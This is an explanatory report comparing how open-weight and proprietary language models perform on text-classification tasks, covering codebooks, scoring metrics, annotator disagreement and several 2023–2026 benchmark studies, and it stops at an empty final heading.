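# Open-weight and proprietary language models on text classification: how large the gap is and whether it persists

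## What is compared, and how a classification score is computed

Text classification means assigning each text in a collection a label from a fixed list. The texts may be news reports, tweets, speeches or chat messages, and the labels may be topics, stances, types of event, or "harmful" and "not harmful". Social scientists classify texts to turn them into data they can count, and online platforms do it to moderate what users post. People once did most of this work by hand, or labelled enough examples to train a small program to do it. Since about 2023, many researchers have used large language models, which are general-purpose systems that generate text in reply to written instructions.

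A researcher who uses a language model to classify text has to choose between proprietary and open-weight models. Proprietary models, such as Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT series, run only through their owner's service. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The choice matters for reasons other than accuracy. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) points out that running a model on the researcher's own machine avoids per-request charges, keeps restricted data on that machine and makes the exact version easy to preserve. Early comparisons found that open-weight models were worse at classification than OpenAI's, but newer comparisons disagree about how much of that gap remains.

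### From codebook to label

Classification by prompting starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules that a human or model annotator uses to choose a label. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook as containing a definition of each class, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and examples. The paper tests language models on a published codebook that has four classes for statements about the results of European Council summits: credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and descriptive.

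The researcher puts the codebook into a prompt, adds the text to classify and asks for one of the allowed labels. Long codebooks need an extra step. For a scheme with twelve types of event in reports of political violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li had a program retrieve the codebook entries relevant to each report, and put only those into the prompt. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) summarises work by Halterman and Keith on measuring concepts from political science, which found that the validity of measurements changed materially when the prompt contained the codebook's actual text and not just the name of a label. This text is often unavailable. Most of the studies re-run for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had never published their codebooks, so the replicators rebuilt them from the articles, using GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid. The rebuilt codebooks used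 a rule of at most ten words for "yes", another for "no", a third for borderline cases, and five keywords.

A program must extract the label from the model's answer, which may be a bare label, a label with some reasoning, or a small structured record. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that a failed extraction produces a wrong label and no error message. Hilbig counts a response as unusable if the program cannot parse it, its structure is wrong, or its label is not on the list. With one text per prompt, only 95 of 147,825 responses in Hilbig's benchmark were unusable. With ten texts per prompt, the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of the items on one task, and in a separate check GPT-5.5 did so for 68% on another.

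The score also depends on how the researcher treats unusable responses. Suppose a model returns 450 usable answers for 500 texts and 405 of them are right. Its accuracy is 0.90 if the researcher discards the other 50, as Hilbig does in the main comparison, and 0.81 if the researcher counts them as errors. So-called decision models, which first went on sale in September 2026, avoid this problem because they can only return one of the labels declared in advance. Ibrahim and Zaki recorded no invalid answers in 23,703 calls to such models.

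The last step is to compare each extracted label with the gold label, the one that human annotators gave the same text.

### Open-weight, open-source and proprietary models

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model, train it further and share a frozen copy, but they don't reveal how the developer made it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* therefore requires the training code as well as the weights, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system.

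Few models meet this standard. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, and that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the definition requires. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, reserve the term "fully open" for the rare exceptions. Their leading example is Pythia, a set of sixteen models of different sizes, for which the non-profit EleutherAI published the training code, the corpus and intermediate versions saved during training.

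Usage in the literature is looser than this. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests from behavioural science, lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models as "open-source", and nearly every "open" model in the comparisons of text classification is open-weight only. The distinction does not affect the score, but it matters for checking whether the test texts were already in a model's training data, because outsiders can do this only when the release is fully open.

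OpenAI now has both proprietary and open-weight models. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, respectively. The larger model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor and the smaller in 16 GB of memory, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets users modify and deploy both. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) called them "open-source", while OpenAI called them "open-weight". "Open-weight" is the accurate term because, as Stoltz and colleagues observe, OpenAI disclosed little about the training data beyond its scale and its focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The headline of Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) also says that OpenAI kept its most valuable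 intellectual property to itself.

The early studies could fairly be described as "open against OpenAI", but that description no longer separates the two groups cleanly. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026), a benchmark that includes sorting scientific papers by title and abstract, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as proprietary and its gpt-oss-120b as open-weight. Google and Alibaba also have models in both groups. Some studies divide models differently. Hilbig compares models that fit on one laptop with models reached through a company's paid service. The second group includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Mozilla treats it as an open model. The "API advantage" in that study is therefore close to, but not the same as, the gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

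### Prompting, fine-tuning and encoder classifiers

A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds a few labelled examples. Neither changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, the researcher updates the weights by training the model further on labelled examples of the task, often hundreds or thousands.

Instruction tuning is also further training, but the developer does it once and for a different purpose. A model that has only been pretrained on general text continues whatever text it receives. Training it on many tasks phrased as written instructions enables it to apply a codebook it has not seen before. The word "Instruct" in a name such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model that Tai and Li used, indicates this step.

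Encoder classifiers, the older alternative, are small models such as RoBERTa or DistilBERT that output a label instead of generating text. DistilBERT is a compressed version of the earlier model BERT and was trained to reproduce its outputs. Encoder classifiers get no codebook and have to learn the rule from labelled examples alone, so changing the rule requires new labels and new training.

OpenAI drew this contrast when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models made for classification, in October 2025. The models take a written policy and a text as input and return a verdict with reasoning, so a platform can change its rules just by editing the policy. But OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better.

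### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

In a hypothetical set of 500 posts, 100 are harmful according to the gold labels. Model A correctly labels 80 of the harmful posts but also labels 40 harmless posts as harmful. Model B correctly labels only 60 of the harmful posts but mislabels just 10 harmless ones. Each model's results fall into four groups: true positives (TP, harmful posts labelled harmful), false positives (FP, harmless posts labelled harmful), false negatives (FN, harmful posts labelled harmless) and true negatives (TN, harmless posts labelled harmless). Model A has 80 TP, 40 FP, 20 FN and 360 TN, and model B has 60 TP, 10 FP, 40 FN and 390 TN. All the usual scores are calculated from these four counts.

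| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| F1 for "harmful" | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Macro-F1 | sum of the F1 scores of all classes / number of classes | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.651 | 0.648 |

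Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it also requires the F1 for "harmless", which is 0.923 for A and 0.940 for B.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Model A labels 24% of the posts harmful, and 20% are harmful according to the gold labels. Two annotators assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656 of the posts. Observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.651.

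B is better by two points of accuracy, A is better by two points of F1, and they are nearly equal on macro-F1 and kappa. All of these comparisons are valid, and the better choice depends on how the model is used. A platform that sends every flagged post to a human reviewer would want A, because missing a harmful post is worse than reviewing a harmless one, while a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically would probably want B.

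Accuracy alone is a poor measure when one class dominates. A program that labels all 500 posts harmless has an accuracy of 0.80 but a kappa of zero. Real data are also often imbalanced. In the European Council corpus, 60.5% of the statements are descriptive, so a program that always answered "descriptive" would have an accuracy of 0.605 but a macro-F1 of only 0.19. Most studies therefore report some form of F1, though the form varies. Hilbig uses the F1 of the positive class for yes/no tasks and macro-F1 for tasks with several classes, while Ibrahim and Zaki report macro-F1 and accuracy throughout.

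The gap between proprietary and open-weight models is the difference between their scores on the same items, measured in points of 0.01. Some sources instead give the gap as a lag in months. The choice of metric can determine which side leads when the gap is small, even apart from sampling error and the question of which model should represent each side. The four best models in Hilbig's benchmark are within 2.1 points of one another in mean F1, which is the same distance as between A and B, whose order changes with the metric.

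### When the human annotators disagree

All these formulas assume that the gold label is correct. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on codebooks, states this assumption explicitly for its simulations, in which expert annotators apply the codebook without error, but real annotators make errors. After several rounds of training and discussion, the original coders of the European Council statements reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. Independent coders who worked from the released codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suspect that the first team had settled some of the boundaries in conversation and never fully written them down. A language model, like the second team, has only the codebook, but the researcher scores it against the first team's labels.

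A low F1 can therefore have causes outside the model. Tai and Li propose reading five to ten texts from each major pattern of error and checking which label the codebook supports. If it clearly supports the gold label, the model erred; if it clearly supports the model's answer, the gold label is wrong; and if the wording is unclear, the codebook needs fixing. They found fixable defects in both codebooks they examined. Rewriting the faulty entries reduced the diagnosed errors on new texts, with the same model and settings.

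High agreement between human and model can also mislead. *What is a protest anyway?* gives the example of a codebook that fails to exclude violent events from its definition of a protest. Human and model then both count violent events as protests, so the score is excellent even though both have measured the wrong thing.

Random mistakes in the gold labels shrink the measured difference between two models. If a tenth of the labels in a yes/no task are wrong, independently of the models' errors, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), or 0.8*a* + 0.1. A real difference of five points then appears as four, and even a perfect model scores 0.90. Systematic mistakes are worse because they favor the model that more often makes the same mistakes as the annotators, and a larger sample doesn't remove this bias.

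Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from such scores. One is that proprietary models are still ahead. Among the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested in 2026, a proprietary model scored best on each of the 18 tasks. Another, which Hilbig draws for many tasks in political science, is that open-weight models now do as well or nearly as well. The third is that labelled examples matter more than whether a model is open-weight or proprietary, since RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned in 2023 still beat the best zero-shot model of 2026 on 9 of the 17 tasks where Ibrahim and Zaki could compare them.

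## The view that proprietary models are still ahead

Proprietary models led the early comparisons on text classification, and in September 2026 they still had the best score on every task that Ibrahim and Zaki gave to 19 language models. The 2026 results are better evidence, because the early comparisons set OpenAI's models against open-weight ones that were probably much smaller. However, the size of the 2026 lead depends a good deal on which proprietary and open-weight models are compared.

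### The early comparisons

Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with several open-weight models on eleven political annotation tasks. The texts were tweets and news articles about content moderation, and tweets by members of the US Congress. Some tasks were yes/no questions, such as whether a tweet was about politics. Others had more than two labels. In one, the model classified a tweet as for, against or neutral on repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. In another, it chose among fourteen policy frames, the angles from which a text presents an issue.

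Alizadeh and colleagues used gold labels from trained political science students and scored the models only on texts where two annotators had agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes ambiguous texts, on which models might differ most. The human benchmark came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who labelled texts under the same instructions.

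Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on all eleven tasks. Llama-2 70B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, beat them on nine. HuggingChat, a chat service that ran a version of the older Llama-1, beat them on eight, and Llama-2 13B on only six. This gave researchers at the time a practical reason to choose OpenAI. Either of its models could safely replace crowd workers on any of these tasks, whereas an open-weight model might do worse than the people it replaced.

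But beating crowd workers is a low standard, and a count of tasks doesn't show how far apart the models were. In the direct comparison, Llama-2 70B beat GPT-3.5 on five of the eleven tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that open-weight models were approaching GPT-3.5. They recommended trying two or three of them and keeping the best.

A default setting also made one of the open-weight models look worse than it was. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At HuggingChat's default temperature of 0.9, two runs on the same texts gave the same label only 46.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-3.5 at its default of 1.0. When Alizadeh and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.2, these figures rose to 84.8% and 97.6%, and HuggingChat's accuracy on a stance task rose from 53.7% to 70.7%. GPT-3.5 was still more consistent, so the setting explains only part of the difference.

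Pangakis and Wolken (2024) found a larger gap in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. They used GPT-4 to repeat 27 yes/no annotation tasks from 11 published studies. The tasks included finding posts that contain fear speech on the social network Gab and separating political from military texts written during Cold War crises. The prompts were few-shot, and the scores come from 1,000 texts per task that were not used to refine the prompts. GPT-4 had a mean F1 of 0.66. Mistral-7B, the only open-weight model they tried, scored 0.16 lower on average, or about 0.50.

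The human labels in this comparison came from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers, so neither model is likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4's lead is therefore hard to attribute to memorised answers.

Its weakness is that it compares GPT-4 with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds it on grounds of competition and safety, and the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not given parameter counts for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or their successors either. The closest published figure is for the earlier GPT-3, which had about 175 billion parameters according to another review, *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023). That is 25 times the size of Mistral-7B and 2.5 times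 that of Llama-2 70B. If GPT-4 is at least as large as GPT-3, it is at least 25 times the size of Mistral-7B, and the 16-point gap reflects that difference as well as the difference between a proprietary and an open-weight model. The data don't show how much each contributes. Pangakis and Wolken also write that such a gap may be expected from a significantly smaller model.

The early tests therefore show which models a researcher should have picked in 2023 or 2024. They included hardly any open-weight models of comparable size, so they provide little evidence about whether such models would have been behind.

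### Eighteen social science tasks in September 2026

Ibrahim and Zaki designed their study to evaluate decision models, but they included ordinary language models for comparison and published every model's score on every task. Those scores are the strongest current evidence for a proprietary lead.

The tasks, test items, gold labels and prompts come from an evaluation suite that Ziems and colleagues published in 2024. Ten of the 18 tasks concern a single short text, for example its emotion, its stance or whether it contains misinformation. Six concern conversations, for example whether a discussion will turn toxic, and two concern longer documents. Each task has at most 500 items, and there are 7,977 in total.

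Ibrahim and Zaki gave all 19 language models the same zero-shot prompts, with one added line requesting a confidence rating from 0 to 100. On three pilot tasks, this line changed accuracy by a median of only 0.2 points. They set reasoning mode, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, to "low" for the proprietary OpenAI and Google models and for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The proprietary lead therefore does not come from allowing only proprietary models to reason at length.

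Ten of the models are proprietary: four from Anthropic, three from Google and three from OpenAI. The other nine are open-weight if Mistral Medium 3.5 is included. This report includes it because Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) describes the model as "released as open weights". Ibrahim and Zaki seem to have counted it as proprietary, since its cost of $0.61 per 1,000 items is above the range they give for open-weight models. The choice does not affect the averages below, because the model would not have the best score in either group on any task.

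Ibrahim and Zaki do not compare proprietary with open-weight models as groups, so the averages that follow are this report's own calculations from their published macro-F1 scores. For each task, the gap is the highest proprietary score minus the highest open-weight score. On recognising features of Indian English, for instance, Google's proprietary Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.8 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 54.8, a gap of 5.0 points. The average gap over all 18 tasks is 5.5 points.

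The same calculation can be done for each company separately. The best open-weight scores average 61.9 in every row.

| Proprietary models included | Number of models | Average of their best scores | Average lead over the best open-weight score | Tasks on which they lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 67.4 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Google | 3 | 66.5 | 4.6 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 65.8 | 3.9 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 63.4 | 1.5 | 13 |

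OpenAI's proprietary models, once the main source of the gap, now contribute almost nothing to it in this comparison. They score highest on only one task, predicting toxicity, while Google's models score highest on twelve and Anthropic's on five. Without OpenAI's three models, the average proprietary lead would still be 5.5 points. On five tasks, OpenAI's best proprietary model scores below the best open-weight model. On one of these, stance, the best open-weight model is OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b.

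Comparing open-weight models only with OpenAI's now underestimates the proprietary lead, at least on these tasks. A study that tested the same open-weight models against OpenAI's alone would have reported near parity.

The lead also varies widely by task. It is 1.5 points or less on six tasks and 11 points or more on five, with a maximum of 14.6 on emotion. A proprietary model won every task, but several of the leads were too small to matter to anyone choosing a model.

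### Picking the winners after the fact

The "best proprietary model" in this comparison differs from task to task and can be identified only by scoring the models against gold labels. A researcher with a new task and no labels has to choose one model in advance, and so can't count on choosing the best one. The highest of several scores also partly reflects luck, because the test set may happen to contain fewer of the texts that the top model would misclassify.

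Comparing the best open-weight model with the best proprietary model on each task can be misleading. *ProBel* (2026), a study of propaganda detection in Arabic and English, includes zero-shot results on whether a text is propaganda. In Arabic, the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.672, against 0.646 for OpenAI's GPT-5. In English, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B had 0.683, against 0.657 for GPT-5. By this method, small open-weight models beat both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in each language.

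But different open-weight models won in the two languages. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.437 in English and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.439 in Arabic, both worse than a coin flip. GPT-5 won in neither language but averaged 0.65 across the two, while the best open-weight average was 0.60, from Qwen3-VL-8B in reasoning mode. GPT-5 would therefore have been the better choice for someone who needed one model for both languages.

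The same check on the 18 social science tasks also favors the proprietary side. If each side must use one model for every task, the best proprietary model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which averages 65.8, and the best open-weight model is GLM 5.3, which averages 58.7. The proprietary lead is then 7.1 points, up from 5.5 when each side can choose a different model for each task. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than GLM 5.3 on 15 of the 18 tasks. Both models were still chosen after the results were known, but each was chosen once using nearly 8,000 items, rather than 18 times using a few hundred, so luck has much less influence.

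The lead grows because the open-weight side had gained more from switching between models. Its 18 best scores came from seven different models, and it loses 3.2 points when limited to one, while the proprietary side loses 1.6. So on these data, comparing the best scores on each task shows a smaller lead than a researcher who settles on a single model would see, contrary to the objection that this comparison inflates the lead.

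GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of OpenAI's three models, averages 63.0, which is 4.3 points above GLM 5.3. OpenAI's lead shrinks to 1.5 points when both sides can use a different model for each task, but that comparison gives the open-weight side nine models to choose from and OpenAI only three. The smaller figure therefore does not show that OpenAI's proprietary models have lost their lead. It is safer to conclude that Google's best model is 2.8 points ahead of OpenAI's, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 between them at 64.4.

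Proprietary models had the eight highest averages, but the other two proprietary models each scored below at least one open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 57.9, just below GLM 5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 54.5, below three open-weight models.

Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 0.60 and are tested on a random sample of 500 texts. Each model's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points. If the models make their errors independently, luck alone would make the highest of the ten scores about 3.4 points too high on average. The figure is 3.3 points for nine models and 1.9 for three. Macro-F1 does not behave exactly like accuracy, but the magnitudes should be similar.

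The two errors largely cancel because one side has ten candidates and the other has nine. They may not cancel on a single task if one side has several models of nearly equal ability and the other has one clear leader. Even if all the inflation fell on the proprietary side, 3 or 4 points could not account for the five leads of 11 points or more. It could easily account for the six leads of 1.5 points or less, so it is sensible to treat the two groups as level on those tasks.

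Ibrahim and Zaki faced the same problem when they compared their main decision model with the best language model on each task. They resampled the test items 10,000 times and picked the best language model again each time. One borderline result changed, but every difference that had been statistically significant remained so. They did not use this test to compare proprietary and open-weight models, so the result supports the larger leads only indirectly.

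### Other reasons the lead could be too large or too small

A more serious objection is that several of the open-weight models in the test were old by September 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more than a year old, the version of Qwen3 235B has a July 2025 date in its name, and DeepSeek V3.2 dates from late 2025. The proprietary side included recent models from all three companies. Ibrahim and Zaki also ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with reasoning switched off, because in a first pass it had used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned many empty answers. It still had the best open-weight score on four tasks, and it might have done better with a working reasoning mode.

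The 5.5-point gap measures the lead over these nine open-weight models, and it probably overestimates the lead over all open-weight models available that month. Because the comparison uses the best score on each task, adding open-weight models could narrow the gap but not widen it. It is unknown how much a stronger set of open-weight models would narrow it.

However, Ibrahim and Zaki exclude unusable responses from the scores instead of counting them as errors, which makes the proprietary lead look smaller. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 34 such responses over the whole test and GLM 5.3 gave 167, so counting them as errors would widen Gemini's lead over GLM. The effect is largest on implicit hate speech, where Claude Opus 5, the best proprietary model, gave 4 unusable responses and GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model, gave 102 out of 498. The 11.7-point lead on that task is therefore calculated without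 a fifth of GLM 5.3's responses. But proprietary models do not always give fewer unusable responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 375, more than eight of the nine open-weight models did.

Contamination is harder to assess. All 18 tasks are public benchmarks older than the models, and Ibrahim and Zaki say they cannot rule out that some models saw the test items in training. Memorization could account for part of the proprietary lead, but it could just as well have raised the open-weight scores. Pangakis and Wolken avoided this problem by using restricted labels and also found a proprietary lead, but only over one small model.

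The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. All 18 are in English, and many involve judging qualities on which trained people disagree, such as politeness, humor or empathy. On the 34 political science tasks in Hilbig's benchmark, the best commercial model beat the best model that runs on a laptop by an average of 1.5 points, less than a third of the lead found here.

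## The view that open-weight models now do the job as well

In 2026, three comparisons found that open-weight models classified political texts, harmful social media posts and faulty citations in scientific papers as well as proprietary models, or nearly as well. People who hold this view often add that a researcher should prefer an open-weight model even if it scores slightly lower, because anyone can download it, keep it unchanged and run it on private data.

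### Thirty-four political science tasks on a laptop

The broadest evidence comes from Hilbig, who took 34 tasks from political science papers, replication archives and public datasets. They range from yes/no questions, such as whether a tweet by a member of Congress is uncivil, to sorting open-ended answers from the British Election Study into 50 issues. Most of the texts are in English, but some are Spanish tweets, Italian manifestos and Greek campaign speeches. Thirty-one tasks have 500 items each, and the other three have between 293 and 320.

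Hilbig ran five open-weight models on a single MacBook with 32 GB of memory and four commercial models on their providers' servers. Every model labelled the same items once, and Hilbig did not tune the prompts for any of them. But the settings differed. For example, the laptop models had reasoning switched off, while OpenAI's models had it set to medium effort.

| Model | Weights | Ran on | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
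|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | service | 0.668 | 0.777 |
| gpt-5.5 | proprietary | service | 0.660 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | laptop | 0.648 | 0.770 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | service | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 4 26B | open | laptop | 0.639 | 0.762 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | proprietary | service | 0.632 | 0.748 |
| Mistral Small 24B | open | laptop | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3 14B | open | laptop | 0.608 | 0.749 |
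| Qwen3 30B-A3B | open | laptop | 0.593 | 0.744 |

(The accuracy column leaves out one task in which a text can have several labels.)

Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best of the laptop models, scores 2.0 F1 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.2 below gpt-5.5. To see how much these differences depend on the choice of tasks, Hilbig repeatedly drew 34 tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the means. The 95% interval for Claude's lead over Gemma runs from 0.5 to 3.8 points, so that lead is probably real. The interval for gpt-5.5's lead, −0.7 to 3.3 points, includes zero, so the benchmark doesn't show a clear difference between a model running on a laptop and OpenAI's flagship of the time. Both Gemma models also scored higher than gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheaper model.

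Choosing the best commercial model and the best laptop model for each task gives a similar result. The best commercial models average 0.688 and the best laptop models 0.673, a gap of 1.5 points. A laptop model matched or beat every commercial model on 9 of the 34 tasks.

The gap between proprietary and open-weight models may be smaller still, because Hilbig counts DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, as commercial. DeepSeek had the highest score of all nine models on two tasks, so counting it as open-weight gives open-weight models the top score on 11 tasks and proprietary models the top score on 23. The change could only shrink the 1.5-point gap or leave it the same, since the proprietary side loses a candidate and the open-weight side gains one.

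But Hilbig tested a weaker set of proprietary models than Ibrahim and Zaki, in whose test proprietary models led by 5.5 points. Hilbig included no proprietary model from Google, whose models did best in that test, and Anthropic's entry was a Sonnet model rather than one of its larger Opus models. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that open-weight models have nearly caught up with gpt-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on political texts, but weaker evidence that they have caught up with the best proprietary model. The gap is also larger than the average on tasks with many labels.

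Hilbig concludes that local models can often replace commercial ones, "but not by default". Hilbig advises researchers to label 100 to 300 texts by hand and use them to test a cheap commercial model, a flagship one and at least two local ones.

A sample of that size is enough to identify a bad model, but not to reliably detect a gap of one or two points. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 15% of texts. The measured difference in their accuracy then has a standard error of about √(0.15/300), or 2.2 points, with 300 texts, and 3.9 points with 100. So a researcher choosing between Gemma 4 31B and gpt-5.5 will usually have to decide on grounds other than measured accuracy.

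### Harmful posts, from Llama 2 to gpt-oss

Open-weight models did badly in an early test of content moderation. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of which human raters had judged toxic. They asked each model for a toxicity rating from 1 to 10 and an explanation, in a structured format. Llama 2 13B returned a readable response for only 32% of the comments. Its accuracy on those was 63%, compared with 70 to 73% for four proprietary models from OpenAI and Google. If every unreadable response counted as an error, Llama 2's accuracy would be about 20%.

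Kumar and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 was not adequate for moderators, but most of its failures came from not producing the required format. On the comments for which it gave a usable answer, it was 7 to 10 points worse than the proprietary models at judging toxicity.

Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, returned to the question with newer models. They analysed 3,306 posts from Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that publishes the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. The service had labelled some of these posts rude, intolerant or threatening. More than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post, so the researchers inferred that human moderators had assigned them. Two of the researchers also independently annotated 520 of the rude posts and 786 unlabelled ones.

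The three open-weight models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B and a Qwen3 model. Each can run on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The four proprietary models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All seven received Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the category and had to answer yes or no.

Chou and colleagues report sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of harmless posts that the model does not flag. On posts where the human labels agreed, sensitivity was 81 to 97% for the open-weight models and 72 to 98% for the proprietary ones. Specificity was 91 to 100% for the open-weight models and 93 to 99% for the proprietary ones.

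All the models except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b missed substantially more harmful posts on intolerance and threats than on rudeness. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 91% of posts, while the human annotators agreed with one another on 83 to 92%. A better model could hardly score much higher on rudeness, because humans disagree about the remaining posts.

However, one group could be several points better on average and the ranges would still overlap, because each covers several models and three categories. Such differences matter on a real platform, where most posts are harmless. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, Reddit moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. At that rate, a model with 93% specificity wrongly flags 686 of every 10,000 posts, and one with 99% specificity wrongly flags 98. Both specificities lie within each group's range.

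The proprietary scores also partly reflect a content filter. Chou and colleagues reached GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter blocked some of the prompts, and they counted every blocked prompt as a "yes". In the test for threats, the filter blocked 255 posts sent to GPT-5 and 324 sent to GPT-4o, so it produced a good part of those models' positive answers. They also left out 60 responses in which the open-weight gpt-oss-20b had exceeded the length limit, which probably raised its score a little.

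The two studies together also don't measure how much models improved. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 73% in the 2023 test. Its successor, GPT-4o, was one of the models that agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 98% of posts across the three categories. One generation of models is unlikely to explain such a large jump, and the Bluesky posts may have been easier to judge. The comparison within each study is more reliable, and it shows the open-weight model clearly behind in 2023 and no clear gap in 2026.

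### Ten kinds of citation

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task than Hilbig had and tested newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. The model reads a sentence that cites a paper, along with the passage that should support it. It then decides whether the citation is correct or contains one of nine kinds of error, such as a changed number or a claim broader than the evidence. The dataset has 1,453 citations. Annotators created the errors by distorting correct citations, so the mix of errors may differ from that in published papers.

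The best open-weight and proprietary models scored within a point of each other, and which one led depended on the metric. On macro-F1, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3.5 led with 60.1, followed by OpenAI's proprietary GPT-6.1-sol with 59.1. On micro-F1, which pools all decisions before computing the score, the proprietary Qwen-3.6-Plus led with 80.0, and Qwen-3.5 scored 79.5.

On this task, the only proprietary model that beat Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3.5 on either metric was Qwen-3.6-Plus, which is also from Alibaba. Qwen-3.5 scored higher than GPT-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both metrics. Claude was well behind, with a macro-F1 of 47.3 and a micro-F1 of 71.7.

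Qwen-3.5's one-point lead on macro-F1 is too small to mean much. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 56.8 to 63.5 for Qwen-3.5 and from 56.2 to 61.9 for GPT-6.1-sol. More than half the lead comes from "Other", a leftover category with 18 citations, where Qwen-3.5 had an F1 of 0.06 and GPT-6.1-sol had zero. Macro-F1 weights all ten categories equally, so this difference accounts for 0.6 points of the lead.

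The result suggests that the strongest open-weight and proprietary models in this test are nearly equal, though the test again included no proprietary model from Google. The finding does not extend to models small enough to run on a laptop. Qwen-3.5 has 397 billion parameters and would need about 199 GB of memory even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common level. Two open-weight Qwen models with 14 and 35 billion parameters, closer to the size that Hilbig ran on a MacBook, had macro-F1 scores of only 47 and 49, roughly level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 but more than ten points below the larger Qwen.

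### The argument that close is good enough

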